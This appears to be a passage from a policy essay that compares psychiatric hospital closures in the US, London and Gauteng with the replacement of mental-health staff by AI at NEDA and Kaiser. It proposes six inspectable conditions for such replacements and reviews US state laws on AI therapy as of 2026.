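A provider can count referrals and emergencies to find out what has gone wrong after it has replaced its staff. The three hospital closures and the two cases of automation also suggest what it could check beforehand. These five cases differ most clearly on six questions.

| | United States | London | Gauteng | NEDA | Kaiser |
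|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the replacement running first? | Rarely; about half the planned centers never opened | Yes for long-stay patients, but with too few acute beds | No | Yes, but it did a different job | The online tool started shortly before the phone changes |
| Was money tied to it? | No; grants to the centers ran out | Yes, through dowries | Subsidies came months late | Not known | Not known |
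| Were the hardest cases tested? | No; the centers mostly treated other people | Special units took them, and researchers followed them | No | No; the trial left out people who were already ill | No published test |
| Were outcomes tracked? | Not nationally | Yes, for five years | No | No published follow-up | No published results |
| Was a fallback kept? | Partly; the smaller hospitals still took people back | Yes | None planned | No | Partly; some triage clinicians remain |
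| Was one body responsible? | No | Yes | Yes, the health department | Not after the closure | Yes |

London has the best answers in the table, and its long-stay patients also had the best results. About 3% of the people who left its hospitals died within a year. In Gauteng, deaths equalled about 10% of the number of people moved. The difference is large, but the two counts cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of patient, so the comparison is only rough.

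Five cases cannot show which of the six answers mattered most. London did nearly everything at once and also had more money than most English closures. The cases are not a fair sample either. London is well documented because the health authority paid researchers to study it, and Gauteng and NEDA are well documented because something went badly wrong. A clinic that replaced its counsellors last year, with good results or bad, may have left no public record. Nobody has published what happened to the people who would otherwise have reached a human at NEDA or Kaiser, so ranking those two against the hospital closures would be guesswork.

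The cases are mostly useful for ruling out easy answers. Gauteng's closure went badly with one department in charge of everything, and NEDA's went badly even though Tessa had been running for more than a year when the helpline closed. Comparing outcomes within a single closure gives better evidence than comparing countries, because more of the circumstances are the same. In London, one authority found homes for the long-stay patients before it moved them, but cut acute beds too far. The long-stay patients mostly did well, and the acute service fell into crisis.

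Experience elsewhere was similar. WHO's *Innovation in deinstitutionalization*, a 2014 survey of experts, identified five principles: community services must be in place, staff must be committed to the change, political support must be high and broad, timing is key, and the change needs extra money. Shen and Snowden's *Institutionalization of deinstitutionalization* (2014) reviewed earlier research and concluded that when hospitals closed faster than community services grew, the burden moved to general hospitals, nursing homes, families and prisons. Both drew partly on the same famous closures, so their support is not fully independent.

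### Beds first or services first

In October 2026, at a World Mental Health Day webinar (2026), the World Health Organization (2026) launched *Supporting the transition to community-based mental health and social care*, a guide for countries that want to move away from long stays in psychiatric hospitals. Most of its 146 pages are phases, checklists and templates, according to *Where the Checklist Stops* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). An annex by Cristian Montenegro of King's College London discusses ten questions that countries cannot settle with a template.

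Montenegro declines to give a universal answer on whether to close beds or build services first. If beds close too fast, people end up neglected, homeless or back in hospital. If services open and no beds close, the system may get bigger without treating anyone differently. Managers who wait for perfect conditions may never start.

Montenegro suggests a way to do both in small steps. The hospital groups its residents by home district, opens the service in one district, moves that district's residents there, closes their ward, and transfers the ward's staff and budget to the new service. Then it does the same in the next district.

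A counselling service could introduce AI in the same way. It might start by offering AI to people with mild insomnia in one town and comparing their results with those of similar people who still see a counsellor. If the results were good, the counsellors who had treated insomnia would move, with their budget, to the team that treats psychosis. This would shorten the wait for the service's most severely ill clients, who would gain nothing if the service dismissed the counsellors instead.

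Montenegro also advises managers to find out why staff resist a plan, since a nurse who fears for her job needs a different answer from one who thinks the plan is unsafe. In Gauteng, officials had a memo in which clinicians predicted much of what went wrong. Complaints like the one from Kaiser's therapists are harder to judge, because the therapists have jobs to protect and may also be right about the patients. A provider can tell these motives apart by guaranteeing the jobs for a year and seeing which objections remain.

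Montenegro advises hospitals with almost no money to prepare a few discharges properly instead of emptying the wards at once, and to keep simple records of admissions, discharges and lengths of stay. A small charity with a chatbot could similarly record how many people started using it, how many stopped replying and how many reached a human.

### What a count of closed beds leaves out

In *Why deinstitutionalisation still matters*, Montenegro and three colleagues argue that governments and global health bodies have come to judge reform by what is easy to count, such as beds, coverage and staff numbers. By those measures, reform is far from complete. The paper cites WHO figures for 2024 in which only 9% of countries had fully moved away from psychiatric hospitals. The hospitals still had 62% of psychiatric inpatient beds and received nearly half of mental health spending, while community services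 received 11%.

Bed counts also don't show what happened to the people who left. If two men leave a ward, the count falls by two, even if one moves into his own flat and the other into a shelter where he has less freedom than before. King's Global Affairs (2026) argues in *The Asylum Never Really Closed* that coercion has often moved into shelters and supported housing, which counting beds will never detect. Sá-Fernandes and colleagues likewise note that people who leave a hospital often move to a smaller institution, where they remain cut off from everyone else.

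Researchers can make the same mistake. Shen and Snowden's analysis of 193 countries from 2001 to 2011 found that countries that adopted a mental health policy late were more likely to cut beds in mental hospitals than those that adopted one early. The analysis measured the number of beds as its outcome, so it cannot show whether patients in any of those countries were better off.

Automated services produce figures that are even more tempting to rely on. Software can log every conversation and how long each user waited, but it records the same ending whether the user felt better or gave up. NEDA's report that it connected 1.6 million people with information similarly doesn't show how many of them were helped.

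Montenegro's paper is an argument with no new data, so it does not establish how often bed counts mislead. The London study also suggests that the problem is what people count. It counted house rules, friends and confidants as well as deaths, and so found that the patients had more freedom but still led impoverished social lives. Montenegro's annex recommends asking about similar things: where people live, whether anyone coerces them, whether they have a say, and what they themselves report.

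The paper is also a warning about checklists, including any list of conditions for AI. A manager can meet every condition and still run a service that its clients dread. Montenegro and colleagues want people who have used services to help set priorities and judge results. That would let people with nothing to gain from a completed checklist report when a service is failing its clients.

### Six conditions for replacing a human service

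Each question in the comparison can become a condition for replacing human staff with AI. A condition is useful only if an outsider can check it without relying on the provider's word.

| Condition | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|
| The AI service has already done the job | A list of everything the staff do, with who or what will do each task in future, and records of six months' work with the service's own clients |
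| The money stays with the clients | A protected budget that pays for both services during the changeover, and for human care for anyone who goes back to it |
| It works for the most severely ill | A comparison with the human service that reports their results separately, with the acceptable shortfall fixed in advance |
| Someone independent follows everyone | Results after one year and again after several, including for people who stopped replying or gave up at the first contact |
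| The human service can come back | Staff who still see clients, a written trigger for reversing the change, and a drill with the AI switched off |
| One body answers for each client, and another can stop the closure | A named organization in the contract, a ban on unapproved software changes, and commitments that a court can enforce |

The time periods are judgements, and a riskier service might need longer ones. The rest comes from the cases. A list of tasks would have shown NEDA that Tessa could teach a course on body image but could not take over a conversation with a suicidal child. The list should include work that isn't in any job description, such as noticing that someone didn't eat yesterday's dinner. If the provider expects another charity to take on a task, the inspector should see that charity's written agreement.

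The budget has to allow for the cost per person to rise. In London, care for people who left hospital in the eighth year cost more than twice as much as care for those who left in the first. A service that moves its easiest clients to AI first should expect the later ones to need more human help, and should not promise its funder that the early savings will continue each year.

A service can require proof that AI works for the most severely ill without requiring perfection. In the 2025 American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, the law professor Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on those who promote AI, but thinks they need only show that care is at least as good without a human involved as with one. He compares this with driverless cars, which people sometimes expect to be faultless although human drivers are often terrible. Robert Levenson, another contributor, expects some chatbots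 to miss suicidal clients and asks how often human therapists miss them too. If a service cannot recruit enough severely ill people for a fair test, it can keep its staff for them and still use AI for everyone else.

Follow-up should also continue after people stop using the tool. Trials that end after a few weeks cannot show what happens when users give up chatbots or whether their improvement lasts, and according to the American Academy's report, no study had examined either question.

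The cheapest way for a provider to check its fallback is a drill in which it switches the AI off for a day, without warning most of the staff, and records how many clients reach a person and how long they wait. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) would have failed this drill in June 2023, when it had neither a chatbot nor a helpline.

The last condition has two parts because in Gauteng the body in charge was itself the danger. Civil society groups there had accepted assurances instead of a court order, and one of the officials who persuaded them later regretted it. Someone outside the provider, whether a regulator, a court or the funder, must be able to delay a closing date.

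Meeting all six conditions would be expensive, and unnecessary for minor tasks. Software that books appointments, for example, doesn't need a five-year study first. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist who contributed to the American Academy's report, would decide task by task, comparing the AI with how people do the same job. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, would match the amount of human oversight to the evidence of safety, and wrote in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to treat diagnosed conditions on its own. Under this approach, all six conditions would apply where a mistake could lead to a death and the client may have nobody else to ask.

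### Where AI differs from a hospital closure

Many people who use AI for mental health never had a human service to lose. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report puts the number of users of AI mental health or companion apps in the hundreds of millions, including 25 million for Replika and 660 million for Microsoft's Xiaoice. Some of these users only want company, but no government has enough counsellors for anything like that many people, and a protected budget and a fallback do not help a woman in a town with no therapist.

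For her, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and no help at all, and even a fairly weak tool could be better than nothing. The hospital closures are less relevant here, with one exception. The young Americans who fell ill after 1970 had never been in a state hospital either, but they were still affected by the decision not to build other services for them. If a government cites the popularity of chatbots as a reason not to open a clinic, chatbots have taken the place of a human service that was never opened, so there is no closing date for anyone to challenge.

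An authority orders a hospital to close, but people also take up AI without any official decision, as when a student opens ChatGPT at midnight. In one survey cited in the American Academy's report, a quarter of Americans preferred talking to a chatbot over a human therapist. The report compares such use to taking an over-the-counter medicine, though nobody has approved the chatbots. Rules on the product can cover this kind of use, which conditions on providers cannot reach.

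A funder may still make an official decision later, after noticing that fewer people are calling. Suppose a counselling line has 900 clients with mild problems, who cost £20 each, and 100 with severe ones, who cost £100 each. It spends £28,000, or an average of £28 a client. Then 600 of the mild cases choose to switch to a chatbot. If the funder still pays £28 a client, the line will get £11,200 for the 400 who remain. But they cost £16,000, because all the severe cases have stayed. The line is short of nearly a third of the money it needs, even though everyone who left may be happy with the change. The conditions therefore apply to the funder's decision, though not to the clients' own decisions to switch.

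The most important difference between psychiatric hospitals and a service such as a helpline is that the hospitals took away their patients' liberty, which gave reformers a reason to hurry. Many hospitals still do this. *The Case for Shifting Mental Health Care From Institutions to Communities* (Dissanayake and Ghebreyesus, 2026), a *Time* article by the president of Sri Lanka and the head of WHO, cites WHO figures that about half of the people in such institutions were brought in against their will. A helpline confines nobody, so there is less excuse for closing one early than there was for the hospitals. Its usual fault is that callers wait too long, which is a good reason to add AI quickly, since a chatbot can help people in the queue while the helpline stays open.

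A bad charity in Gauteng harmed only the people sent to it, and some other charities had no deaths, but a faulty update to a chatbot can reach all its users on the same day. A correction can reach them just as fast if someone notices the fault.

### The shortage of therapists

The best argument for using AI widely is that there are too few therapists and new ones take years to train, whereas a company can serve another thousand people with the same software at any hour and at little extra cost. A small benefit to very many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. If 1,000 therapists treat 100 people each in a year, they help 100,000 people. A chatbot that did each person a fifth as much good but reached a million would do twice as much good in total, if benefits can be added up this way. This calculation leaves out any harm to a minority, so results for severely ill people need to be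 reported separately.

Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report also expect AI to help existing therapists. Kacie Kelly points to software for writing clinical notes that has reduced burnout in early use, though it is unclear whether clinicians then see more patients. Kelly also hopes that AI will find people earlier, when their problems are easier to treat. The report found that AI had so far eliminated few jobs in mental health care, so the wholesale replacement of therapists is a risk to prepare for but not yet a general trend.

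The savings from AI are less certain than the shortage. A 2022 review found that online therapy with some human guidance was good value for depression and anxiety, but most of those programs used no AI. Few health systems have checked whether AI reduces emergency visits or hospital stays, and the costs of training staff and connecting the software to medical records may cancel out early gains. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman says that therapy by phone and video can be as good as in-person therapy, but that it has not been convincingly shown to cost less.

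In the report, Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, answers the claim that there is nobody to hire by arguing that the money now going into AI could pay to train staff. On this view, the shortage results from spending decisions, and treating it as unavoidable makes AI look like the only choice.

Whether Turkle is right depends partly on whose money it is. Investors who put a billion dollars into a chatbot company would not otherwise have given the money to a training college, and no health minister can redirect it. But a public insurer deciding between AI licences and trainee posts does face Turkle's choice. The answer also depends on which staff are needed, because triage clinicians train much faster than psychiatrists. Money could ease a shortage of triage or helpline staff fairly soon, but a shortage of psychiatrists only in the 2030s. In the meantime, a provider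 can offer AI to people on the waiting list and pay for training out of the same budget. If it buys the AI and cancels the trainee posts, it will still be short of staff in ten years and could use the shortage to justify AI again.

Turkle has a deeper objection that testing could not fully settle. She argues that a good therapist aims to develop people's capacity for relationships, not necessarily to send them home happier, and that a program that has never lived or lost anyone can only perform empathy. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, answers that the relationship in treatment is a means to an end, so what the chatbot is matters less than whether the person gets better. The Stockholm trial supports Darcy on feelings, since participants felt as close to an AI they believed was human as they did to a person. But Turkle thinks that feeling understood can mislead people. Researchers could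 test part of her claim by tracking how people get on with friends and partners a year later, as psychologists already do in studies of couples. No result would persuade someone who thinks that being heard by a person is valuable in itself, and they could reasonably want the choice of a human therapist to remain.

That choice could end up limited to people who can pay for it. Barron warns of two tiers, in which well-off people get human care assisted by AI and everyone else gets only AI. The clients of the Arizona therapy centres who could not afford $100 a session had already experienced something similar. Kelly wants Medicaid, which covers nearly 40% of American children and young people, to pay for AI tools so that poor families can use them too, but only alongside human care.

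### What the law now requires

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect people seeking therapy against unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. A company may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting work (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025).

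Other states have chosen different rules. The details below come from *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website.

| State | Main rule | In force | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots, but they must identify themselves as AI and may not sell what users type | May 2025 | $2,500 |
| Nevada | No AI may pose as a therapist or be built to do a therapist's work; schools may not use one as a counsellor | July 2025 | $15,000 |
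| Illinois | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 | $10,000 |
| Tennessee | No advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 | $5,000 |

Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws similar to Illinois's in June 2026. Counts of the states with bans vary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine, which Moen does not, and leaves out Utah. Moen also counts 12 laws on companion chatbots in 11 states. Most of these laws require the chatbot to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

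California came close to regulating the kind of triage that Kaiser uses. Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). Software could have added up the answers to a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the total. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, along with another to protect clinicians who overrule a computer's recommendation, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Kaiser's critics therefore still have to rely on the state's older rules on triage and medical necessity.

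The newest laws mostly protect children. In September California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, and on 28 October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, effective January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. There is no federal statute on AI therapy.

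None of these laws contains the six conditions. California's audit comes closest to independent checking, but it covers risks to children, not what happened to the former clients of a closed service. The Illinois ban requires a human to conduct any therapy, which is stricter than Greely's test because it applies however good the AI becomes. But it is weaker in that it does not oblige anyone to provide therapy, so a Chicago clinic could dismiss its counsellors without replacing them.

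Laws on crisis referrals similarly depend on human services. They require chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to a helpline, which gives helplines more work, but the rules Moen describes do not require the companies to pay for the people who answer.
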